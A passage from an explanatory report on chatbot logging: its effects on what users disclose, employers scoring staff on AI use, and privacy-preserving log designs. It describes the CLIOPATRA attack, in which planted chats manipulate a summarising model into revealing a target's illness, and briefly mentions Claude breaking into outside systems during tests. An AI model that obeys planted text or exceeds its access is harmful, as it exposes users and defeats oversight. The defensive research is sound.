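Other studies have found little or no self-censorship. Maaß and colleagues (2024) studied over seven million comments on ten public Facebook pages when a German law against online hate speech came into force. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but they found no other sign of self-censorship. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law and found no direct effect on political expression. The Hong Kong result is hard to interpret, because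 anyone frightened enough to stop posting may also be careful about what they say in a survey.

It is also unclear how far this applies to chatbots, because secret government spying is more alarming than a company's data retention policy. The distinction is less clear when companies refer users to the police.

### People who notice data collection hold back more

Daoust-Braun and colleagues' own study is weaker evidence about cause and effect because it was a one-time survey. They asked 898 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland about searching, expressing opinions and disclosing personal information. Overall, people who noticed data collection more, and those who expected worse consequences from it, reported holding back more.

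Contrary to the researchers' expectations, this link was no weaker among people who felt a strong need to be online or felt that others expected them to be. If that is right, a person with an urgent question may be put off about as easily as someone who is merely curious, which would make chilling effects more harmful. But a survey taken at one point in time can't establish whether people noticed tracking before they began saying less. Naturally cautious people may both notice more tracking and say less, even if the tracking has no effect on them.

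### What chatbot users say and what they do

Chatbot users worry about privacy but tell chatbots private things anyway. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, and 27% their mental health.

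Researchers call this gap between stated concern and behaviour the privacy paradox. I don't think it is evidence against a chilling effect, though some would take it that way. These figures don't show how many health questions the 47% kept to themselves, or why the other 53% never raised the subject.

 Someone can ask about a sore knee and still not mention a lump.

Tran and colleagues also asked participants to rate how appropriate it would be to share their chats with another organisation in hypothetical cases with randomly varied details. Ratings did not differ detectably between a hospital and an insurance company as the recipient, or by the purpose of sharing. People found sharing more appropriate if the company had asked for consent, anonymised the chats and removed personal details. Even with all three safeguards, the predicted rating was only about 41 out of 100, compared with about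 34 without them.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, offers a different explanation of the paradox. In a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users, nearly everyone was concerned about privacy, but knowledge, not concern, predicted whether people protected themselves. This makes sense because a worried user who has never heard of the training switch can't turn it off.

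Zou, of the company Profound, also had people choose between imaginary subscription plans. They would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to stop humans from reviewing their conversations. This was three months before the press reported on Project Lily. People often say they would pay more in such studies than they really would, so the ranking is more informative than the price. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg found a similar pattern among 157 people who considered taking part in research that involved chatting with an AI (*Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*). Longer retention and wider access made them less willing, but using the data to train models did not.

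People don't seem to need to trust AI to use it. In Zou's survey, only 35% to 37% of each major platform's users said they trusted AI in general. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, but people who already trusted it may also have been more likely to choose it.

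DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* (2026) reports that 32% of AI users said they had confided something to a chatbot that they had kept from someone in their lives, such as a parent or a doctor. DuckDuckGo sells privacy, so it benefits from the impression that people overshare. Even if the figure is accurate, it compares what people tell chatbots with what they tell other people. Users could tell a logged chatbot more than they tell a doctor and still tell it less than they would tell an unlogged one.

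### Experiments with AI

The closest thing to a test of monitored AI use comes from paid work. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told some of them that an evaluator would see how often they followed the AI. This visibility lowered the rate at which workers switched to the AI's answer from 30.5% to 26.2%, and their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. The setting differs from ordinary logging, though, because these workers were worried about looking bad to someone who could rehire them, and they weren't typing anything personal.

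Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) came closer to testing honesty in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. They had 127 people talk to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation, and to the others as a companion that would remember it.

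People felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with a chatbot that didn't remember them (5.98 out of 7) than with one that did (5.54). The difference came mainly from people who discussed loneliness on the first day. Among those who discussed hobbies first, comfort was similar with both chatbots, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the one that remembered them.

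The effect on what people said was less clear. They rated their own honesty at about 6.5 out of 7 with either chatbot, which left little room for improvement. Their answers to the forgetful chatbot were about 17% longer, averaging 84 words instead of 71, but the difference was not statistically significant. Memory was also not the only difference between the chatbots, since users were told that one would be free of judgement and the other would get to know them.

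Notices inside a chatbot can lead people to hide personal details. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo gave ten computer science students office-style tasks in a simulated ChatGPT. In the first session, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, whenever a student tried to send names, addresses or similar details, a panel appeared with options to disguise them. Three students disguised everything the panel flagged, and five disguised some of it.

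The study had only ten students and always introduced the panel in the second session, so it can't measure how large the effect is. The researchers also supplied the information, so the students had no secrets of their own to protect. Still, the students mostly kept details they thought the chatbot needed and removed those it didn't, which is closer to sensible caution than to a chilling effect. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants likewise said using a privacy panel had made them more cautious, though this was self-reported.

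Uncertainty about the chance of a data leak may deter people more than the risk itself. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered 610 people an AI shopping assistant that would earn them more money in the experiment but might lead to a worse price later. For some, the cause would be a leak of their personal data, and for others, a lottery with the same odds and loss. When people knew the chance was 30%, about half chose the assistant in either case. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, significantly fewer chose it if the danger was a leak.

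The game had small stakes, but it measured choices. It also resembles the situation of chatbot users, who can learn from a policy that somebody might read their chats but not how likely that is. If the result carries over, a company that published its rate of human review might lose fewer honest users than one that only reserved the right to review.

### Why use can grow while questions go unasked

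Growth in AI use is the most obvious evidence against a large chilling effect, since it shows that logging hasn't driven people away in large numbers. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in 2025, according to Tran and colleagues, and AI use has grown since. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* cites a Pew survey from this year in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots.

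But total use is a poor measure of the questions people are most likely to withhold, because these are a small part of the total. Suppose the number of people using a chatbot grows by 50% in a year, each user wants to ask ten questions a week, and one question in 20 is sensitive. During that year, a scandal leads users to drop a fifth of their sensitive questions.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
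| Users | 100 million | 150 million |
| Sensitive questions people want to ask | 50 million | 75 million |
| Sensitive questions they ask | 50 million | 60 million |
| All questions they ask | 1 billion | 1.485 billion |

Total use rises by almost half, and the number of sensitive questions rises by 20%. A company could therefore truthfully report that people are confiding in its chatbot more than ever, while 15 million questions a week go unasked. The share of sensitive questions falls from 5% to about 4%, but that could also happen if the new users were mostly programmers.

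Logging may also make people more guarded in what they tell a chatbot even if they keep using it, and counts of active users would not show this change. *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, a researcher's article in Tech Policy Press, describes a study in which some participants posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and chose more "appropriate" language once they knew their social media use was being monitored.

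### How much does this matter?

The average effect is probably small. Daoust-Braun and colleagues acknowledge that effects in this field tend to be small, and the chatbot experiments found clearer changes in comfort than in what people disclosed. But a small average effect could hide serious harm to a few people. If 99 users ignore the logging and one doesn't mention suicidal thoughts for fear of a visit from the police, the average barely changes, and none of these studies was designed to detect such a rare case.

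Evidence is mixed on whether the effect grows as more people learn what companies do with their chats. Zou's finding that knowledge predicts protective action suggests it might. But Stubenvoll and Binder (2024), whose experiment Festic and colleagues also review, taught some of 500 mostly female Austrian students about data collection and found no significant effect on their behaviour. Students who learned the facts reported fewer chilling effects over time. Accurate information may relieve vague fears as often as it creates new ones.

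An AI company could run the missing experiment fairly easily. It could show a random group of users a true notice that staff may read their chats, then use software to compare that group's topics with other users' topics, without anyone reading the conversations. It would also need to count the people who saw the notice and left without typing anything.

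## What happens when employers monitor staff use of AI?

When employers count how often staff use AI, some staff inflate the count. When an evaluator can see how often workers take an AI's advice, workers take less of it and make more mistakes. Employers still have good reasons to keep logs, mainly to catch leaks and trace errors. But nobody seems to have measured whether monitoring reduces hidden AI use or just moves it to tools the employer can't see.

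### What an employer can see

Suppose a payroll clerk asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a spreadsheet of salaries, and later asks for help wording a request for leave because of depression. According to Microsoft, the clerk's mailbox stores the prompts and replies, and the employer can search them. The table lists what the main monitoring tools could show.

| Tool | What it could show | Main purpose |
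|---|---|---|
| Copilot Dashboard | How much the clerk's group uses Copilot | Tracking adoption |
| Usage report | The clerk's number of prompts and active days | Tracking adoption |
| Audit log | When the clerk used Copilot, and that it opened the salary file | Investigations |
| Communication compliance | Any prompt that software flags as a threat, harassment or a leak | Catching misuse |
| eDiscovery, a legal search tool | The full text of both requests | Lawsuits and investigations |

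By default, some of these tools limit what employers can see about individual staff. The dashboard leaves out groups of fewer than ten people, though Microsoft lets an administrator lower the minimum to five. In a group of five, a manager who knows that four people rarely use Copilot can guess that most of the recorded use is by the fifth. The usage report for Copilot Chat hides names by default, according to Microsoft. In October 2025, Microsoft began adding prompt counts for individual staff with a full Copilot licence.

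Microsoft keeps audit logs for 180 days by default. The employer's policies determine how long chat text is kept. If several policies or legal holds apply, the text is kept for the longest period any of them requires.

As with Copilot, administrators of a ChatGPT business workspace can read any conversation in it. Employers can also link Claude Code activity to a named developer.

### Two uses of the same log

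An employer looking for leaks needs the content of a few conversations. Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery* gives the example of checking whether anyone used a sensitive report in a prompt. Software can do most of the searching, so nobody has to read unrelated conversations, such as a clerk's request for leave. Microsoft's tools can also prevent leaks by warning or blocking an employee who tries to paste credit card numbers into an outside chatbot on a company computer.

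An employer that scores staff on their AI use needs much less information about each person than one investigating a leak, perhaps only a monthly count of prompts, but it needs a named count for everyone. Although the count is only metadata, scoring can affect more employees than a leak investigation does, because everyone's pay may depend on it. A count also can't distinguish useful prompts from pointless ones, so an employer that suspects cheating has to read the prompts.

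Cost is another reason to track employees' AI use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had not limited employees' use.

### Companies that grade AI use

Meta's head of human resources told staff that AI-driven impact would be one focus of their 2026 appraisals, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. An employee then built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and named the 250 who used the most tokens. The top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, worth roughly $1.4 million at list prices. Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor the chief technology officer, who had encouraged unlimited use, made the top 250. The leaderboard closed two days after the press exposed it.

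Amazon had an unofficial leaderboard too, called Kirorank. Employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb it, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, and Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026. In October, an Amazon vice president wrote in a memo to engineers that token counts and lines of code are "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. But the vice president also wrote that usage figures correlate well with useful output, and encouraged managers to compare the heaviest and lightest users on their teams. In the same memo, the vice president told engineers that they haven't failed if they find AI doesn't help with their work.

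That is a sensible rule, but an engineer has to trust the manager to follow it. A nervous engineer would be safer using some tokens unnecessarily.

Other companies are changing what they reward, which *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) attributes to rising costs. Stoller's *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved.

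In a lawsuit against Meta, 26 employees alleged in July 2026 that the company had chosen whom to lay off using measures including token dashboards, keystroke data and algorithmic rankings. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and they argue that someone on leave can't accumulate these scores. Meta said that the claims lack merit and that decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

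No court has ruled on the allegations, but the objection to the scores applies whether a person or a computer made the decisions. Either would put a new mother at the bottom if they ranked staff by raw token counts without adjusting for her leave.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

Press reports show that staff game these measures, but not how much. The best measurement comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studied a large Chinese medical-device company. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an internal AI assistant. Hardly anyone used it, so from April the company required each of these staff to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who repeatedly missed the target faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

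The quota got people to try the assistant. The share who had ever used it rose from 14.8% at the end of March to 59.1% at the end of June. But 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use more than doubled in the last working days of each month as people rushed to meet the quota.

The company logged the full text of every query, so the researchers could examine what employees asked as well as how often. They used a language model to judge whether each query related to the employee's job, and checked a sample of its answers against human judgements. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were either unrelated to the employee's job or exact repeats of queries the employee had already made that month.

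Headquarters cut the target to 100 in July after complaints that it took too much time. The memo announcing the change was vague, so 19 branches switched immediately, others switched later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. The uneven timing created a natural experiment, in which the researchers compared branches that had switched with branches that hadn't.

| Monthly effect of the lower target, per employee | Estimate |
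|---|---|
| All queries | Down 28.7, or 30% |
| Repeated or off-task queries | Down 26.0 |
| Other work queries | Down 2.7, not statistically significant |
| Sales, among sales staff | Up 7% |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were of no use to the company. The branches did not switch at random, but before the switch they were similar and their use of the assistant followed similar trends.

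The sales figure is harder to believe. It comes from about 500 salespeople in eight branches, and the time saved can't easily explain it. Even if each junk query took five minutes, 26 fewer would free only about two hours a month, little more than 1% of working time. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff may also have used the assistant for better purposes or stopped neglecting customers at the end of the month, but the data can't separate these explanations.

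The company changed the target because employees complained. Its logs contained all the evidence of gaming, but it didn't check them before making the change. Checking them would have meant reading a large number of personal queries, many of which staff had typed only because of the quota.

### When an evaluator can see who relied on AI

Workers who expect to lose credit for using AI do the opposite. The clearest evidence is Almog's experiment with freelancers, who each sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" or "oven". If an AI system disagreed, they could keep their first answer or switch to the AI's. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

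An HR specialist then scored all the freelancers, and 30% would get another job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third, the specialist saw only their accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The freelancers all knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be next time.

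Even so, the visible workers took the AI's advice less often, which made them less accurate. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better. They also didn't become more selective about which advice to reject. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the other workers' results, to match the visible workers' rate, the benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly the same level as the visible workers'.

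Almog explains this with a simple model in which *p* is the worker's confidence in their own answer and *k* is the chance that the AI is right. Switching to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below *k* maximises accuracy. But a worker who expects evaluators to penalise AI use switches only when *p* is below *k* − *c*, where *c* is the expected penalty, measured in accuracy.

Almog's data gives an idea of how large *c* might be. When some of the freelancers later scored other workers' profiles, each extra percentage point of AI use lowered a profile's score by 0.36 points, while each extra point of accuracy raised it by one. If workers expected evaluators to be as harsh as they were, the cut-off would fall from 85% to 49%. Someone only half sure of their own answer would then ignore advice that was right 85% of the time.

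The model also covers companies that reward AI use, which makes *c* negative. Workers then switch to the AI even when they have better reason to trust their own judgment, and accuracy falls again. An employer who wants accurate work should therefore neither reward nor penalize AI use, but it is hard to convince workers of this once managers can see the usage figure. In Almog's experiment, telling workers that the specialist already thought highly of them made no difference.

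People also hold back from using AI for reasons other than money. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants relied less on the AI and did worse when they were observed, even though being observed didn't affect their pay or reputation.

These were short tasks for strangers. A radiologist who has worked with the same manager for ten years may worry less about looking lazy, or may worry more because they have more to lose.

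### Does monitoring make people break rules?

Monitoring may also make people feel less responsible for their conduct. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, stealing equipment and working slowly on purpose. This could be because employers are more likely to monitor workplaces where people already misbehave.

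The second study avoids that problem. The researchers gave about 200 other employees a set of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored half cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people subconsciously leaving the policing to whoever is watching them. They also recommend treating staff fairly and presenting monitoring as a way to help them, according to Advisory Board (2022).

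The result seems to conflict with what happened under the trucking mandate, when violations of the hours rules fell sharply. But those devices measured what the rule limited, and drivers may have sped to make up for lost time. Monitoring can probably enforce a specific rule while making people less careful about what it doesn't record. Neither of Thiel and colleagues' studies concerned AI, so how far this applies to someone pasting a contract into an unapproved chatbot is a guess.

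### Why staff hide their use of AI

In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 94% of American knowledge workers said they used AI at work, and about three in four said they were open about it with managers and colleagues. Atlassian sells workplace software with AI features, so it benefits when people believe everyone uses AI.

A larger survey found more concealment. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and 57% of employees who used AI admitted to hiding it, for instance by passing off its output as their own work. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped pay for the survey. The two results are compatible, since someone can talk freely about using AI and still not disclose that it wrote a particular report. Both figures may be too low. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale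 and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake.

Workers have reason not to disclose that they use AI. In an Atlassian experiment, nearly 1,000 workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. In another experiment, engineers reviewed identical code and rated its author as less competent if they believed AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*.

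An employee at a company that scores AI use may want the dashboard to show frequent use without leaving traces of AI in any particular piece of work. They could achieve both by running pointless queries and hiding the useful ones.

### The employer's case

Employers can't ignore hidden AI use, because someone is accountable for the results. If a payroll clerk pastes a salary file into a personal ChatGPT account, the employer can't search for the file, delete it or tell staff exactly what leaked. OpenAI may also train on the file, since consumer accounts allow this by default. Samsung restricted staff use of chatbots in 2023 after engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT.

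Employers' other concern is mistakes. The Decoder reports that an internal Amazon briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to changes engineers had made with AI's help. Amazon responded by requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted code from junior and mid-level staff. The rule works only if Amazon knows which code is AI-assisted. Junior engineers may not mention using AI if they fear looking incompetent or don't want to wait for approval, and a log from the coding tool would then be the only reliable record.

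This is a strong argument for logging the approved tools but a much weaker one for using the logs to rank people, because an engineer who expects the logs to count against them can use a different tool.

### Does monitoring reduce hidden use?

Monitoring could lead staff to use personal AI accounts less or more. Blocking software stops a clerk from pasting a salary file into a chatbot on a company laptop, but the clerk can still photograph the screen with a phone. An approved assistant with a good reputation may draw people away from personal accounts, though they may go back if they learn that a manager can see their prompts. Huxiu also describes Chinese technology companies that expect staff to keep up with AI but won't pay for it, so employees buy their own subscriptions, for up to 2,000 yuan a month, and those chats never reach the employer's logs.

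The Chinese quota study covered only the internal assistant, so it can't show whether users gave up outside chatbots or kept them for real work and used the official tool to fill the quota.

A large employer could test whether monitoring pushes staff towards unapproved AI tools by telling staff in some randomly chosen offices that managers will see each person's usage, and telling the rest that managers will see only group totals. It could then compare the offices' total traffic to unapproved AI sites, without identifying who visited them, and use an anonymous survey to ask about AI use on personal phones. If it counted only prompts in the approved tool, it might conclude that staff were using AI less when they had switched to other tools.

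### What employers must tell staff

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them. Like the Act's logging duties, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027. AI that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour generally counts as high-risk. An ordinary writing assistant doesn't, even if the employer logs every prompt. A system that used AI to rank staff from those logs probably would. A plain spreadsheet of token counts probably isn't an AI system, so the rule might not cover employers who use one to score staff.

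The GDPR already covers this monitoring. An employer needs a legal basis for recording how staff use AI, and must tell them what it records and why. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because an employee can't easily refuse. An employer that collected prompts to catch leaks would also have to justify using them in appraisals. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not checked whether he knew beforehand how far the monitoring went.

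In Germany, the works council, which staff elect to represent them, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Logging individual employees' use of Copilot would very likely require this agreement. In January 2024, however, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company couldn't see what they typed. This arrangement gave employees more privacy from their employer but left the employer without evidence if something went wrong.

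American law varies by state. Since 2022, New York has required employers that monitor email or internet use to give new staff written notice, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. New York's notice can be very general, so an employee may learn that monitoring is possible without learning that anyone counts their prompts. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal to tell staff.

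California gives employees of larger businesses the right to see the personal data their employer holds on them. From January 2027, the state will also require these employers to give notice, and in some cases a way to opt out, when they use automated technology to make decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. These requirements apply only if the technology replaces or nearly replaces human judgement, so they may not apply to an employer whose managers consider the token rankings but decide for themselves.

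## Which designs protect users and keep the evidence?

An organisation can protect users fairly well and still keep most of the evidence if it holds full logs for a short time, lets someone else control access to them, and publishes only totals. The evidence it loses is mostly about rare failures, failures that develop slowly, and misuse by whoever controls access.

### How Clio summarises chats

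Aggregation means reporting patterns across many chats without showing anyone the chats themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. For research, it works like this:

1. A model reads each chat and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details.
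2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

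An analyst might see a cluster called "arrange travel for medical treatment" and its size, but not an individual Houston traveller or their hospital. Analysing 100,000 chats this way cost about $49 in 2024.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats covering 20 broad topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because Claude was evasive about such material. The researchers also checked summaries of 200 real chats by hand and found 96% accurate. The main mistake was leaving out some requests in long chats that covered several subjects.

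Anthropic's researchers then ran Clio on 5,000 real chats and found no private information in the final clusters. They defined private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. But Anthropic was testing its own system, and nobody had written the chats to defeat the filters.

Clio has helped Anthropic find abuse that is invisible in any single chat, such as many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic when none broke the rules individually. Anthropic also used it to find harmless chats that its safety classifiers kept flagging, including requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Fixing such errors spares users from unnecessary human review.

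Aggregate statistics can also inform the public. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 chats from one week, in which about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. That is around five chats, and chance could easily have made it three or eight, but it is still good evidence that such chats were rare.

Anthropic can also link Clio's results to individual accounts. When it searches for abuse, it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can see the results and read flagged conversations. The privacy figures therefore apply only to research runs. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not automatically act against accounts based on clusters alone.

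Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many chats. Its results are also hard to check. In 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used it to study about 250,000 chats, but they saw only the clusters it produced. Anthropic acknowledged that if a badly worded question led to misleading clusters, nobody could read the chats to notice. For example, if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each chat, Claude will report a fault even where there was none. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had made them misleading.

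### Can summaries leak private details?

Before publishing the clusters from these studies, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description contained phrases distinctive of that software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will make people harder to identify but also hide problems that affect few users.

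In a harsher test, Clio leaked private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a copy of Clio that they ran on their own computers, using artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats designed to join the target's cluster and make the summarising model reveal details. The attack exposed the target's illness in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker's confident answers were almost always right. A model that checked the summaries for private information missed major leaks.

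Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because outsiders don't know when a study will take place and each study uses only a random sample of chats. The experiment included the target's chat and all the planted ones in the data. If a real study sampled one chat in 1,000, the target's chat would have a 0.1% chance of being included, and an attacker would have to write about 50,000 chats to get 50 into the sample.

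Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors already send AI companies huge numbers of automated chats, and that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. Anthropic's argument seems stronger for now, but it depends on keeping the timing secret and on the size of the sample. The experiment still shows that several filters can fail together, because they all rely on language models that a planted chat can manipulate.

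### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A company computes a result from its users' data and adds random noise. The method is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of e^ε:

Pr[result with the person's data] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it], and the same with the two sides swapped.

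A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, protects people more. Suppose a company publishes how many users asked about a particular illness last month, counting each user at most once. It can meet the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a standard distribution. Suppose also that a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that you are one of those users. The table shows how sure the published count could make the neighbour in the worst case.

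| ε | Average error in the count | Neighbour's highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 users | 11% |
| 1 | 1 user | 23% |
| 5 | 0.2 users | 94% |

At ε = 0.1, an error of ten hardly matters if 5,000 people asked about the illness, but it makes the count useless if only three did. Each new report about the same people also weakens their protection, because the privacy budgets add up. Ten monthly reports at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 1.

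Summaries are harder to protect than counts, because you can't add a random number to a sentence. In *Urania* (2025), a language model picks keywords from each chat, and the system uses differentially private methods to group the chats and decide which keywords are common enough to release. The summaries use only the released keywords, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model leaving out names.

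The guarantee also holds whatever the other chats contain, so an attacker can't defeat it by planting some. But the output loses detail. A summary built from common keywords could show that many people ask about chemotherapy and travel, but perhaps not that the agent keeps booking hotels too far from the hospital. Even a catastrophe should barely change the output if it happens to only one person, so differential privacy works well for public statistics but is useless for investigating incidents. It also protects only what the company publishes. If the company keeps the original chats, a court or a thief could still obtain them.

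### Recording only around a trigger

An AI agent could have a recorder like a car's, which saves data only when an event such as a crash triggers it. For example, an AI travel agent's software might hold the agent's last 50 steps in temporary memory, including messages, tool calls and the pages it read, with new steps replacing the oldest. The software would copy those 50 steps, and the next 20, to permanent storage after certain events, which could include a payment, a deleted file, a connection to an unapproved address, an alert from a classifier or a complaint from the user.

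This would protect people from profiling, since a month of uneventful use would leave almost no data from which to build a profile. The table applies the idea to some of the failures described earlier.

| Failure | Would it trigger the recorder? |
|---|---|
| An agent buys two tickets | Yes, at each payment |
| An agent breaks into an outside system | Yes, if it connects to an unapproved address |
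| Hidden instructions in an email make an assistant leak data | Probably not, because it reads email and writes text all day |
| A chatbot gives slightly bad advice about a medicine | Only if the patient complains before the software overwrites the chat |
| A hiring tool marks down older applicants | No, because each score looks normal on its own |

Even when the recorder starts saving, it may already have overwritten the steps that caused the error. If the traveller mentioned the date 200 steps before the purchase, an investigator would see the agent buy the wrong ticket but not the ambiguous request that led to it. Crash recorders had the same problem when they saved only the last five seconds before a crash.

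Anthropic's search for break-ins by Claude gives a rough idea of how selective a trigger can be. A recorder triggered by the signs of internet access used in that search would have discarded 98% of the transcripts and kept all the evidence of the four incidents. But Anthropic chose those signs after it knew what to look for. When the first incident happened in January, its engineers believed these tests had no internet access, so they might not have thought of that trigger.

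A random sample can catch some of what the triggers miss. OpenAI says that for one of its services it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. Suppose a company handles ten million chats a month and keeps a random 1% as well as the flagged ones. If a fault affects one chat in 10,000, the sample will contain about ten examples, which may be enough for someone to notice a pattern. But the sample has a 99% chance of missing a break-in that occurs in a single chat.

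### Making logs tamper-evident

A log is poor evidence if the organisation under investigation can quietly edit it. Hash chaining makes edits detectable. A hash function turns any record into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same one. In a hash chain, the software computes each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

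hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Suppose the travel company changes record 40 to make it look as though the traveller asked for 4 March. Hash 40 no longer matches the record. If the company recomputes hash 40, hash 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

The company could still recompute the whole chain, so it would regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or a customer. The outsider can't read the log from the hash, but can later use the hash to prove that someone changed the log. If Tesla had deposited hashes of its crash files with an outsider, the lawyers in the Florida case could have shown without a hacker's help that the missing file had existed.

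A company can delete a user's chat without breaking a hash chain if it stores the chat's content separately and builds the chain from a hash of that content. It then deletes the content but keeps the hash, because a missing record would break the chain. The company should mix a secret random value into each hash and delete that value along with the chat. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, compute its hash and see whether it matched.

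Hash chaining doesn't reduce oversight, but it does little for privacy and doesn't ensure that a log is accurate. If the software never recorded an action, or recorded it wrongly, the chain preserves the mistake. A log may also leave out who authorised an action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. A tamper-evident log could prove that the agent bought two tickets, but without a record of the traveller's permission it wouldn't be enough to settle who should pay for the second.

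### Giving someone else the keys

Another way to prevent abuse of logs is to divide control of them. In the system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), a business keeps its AI logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring checks a rolling window of this data for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen login details. Alerts go to the business, whose staff investigate them.

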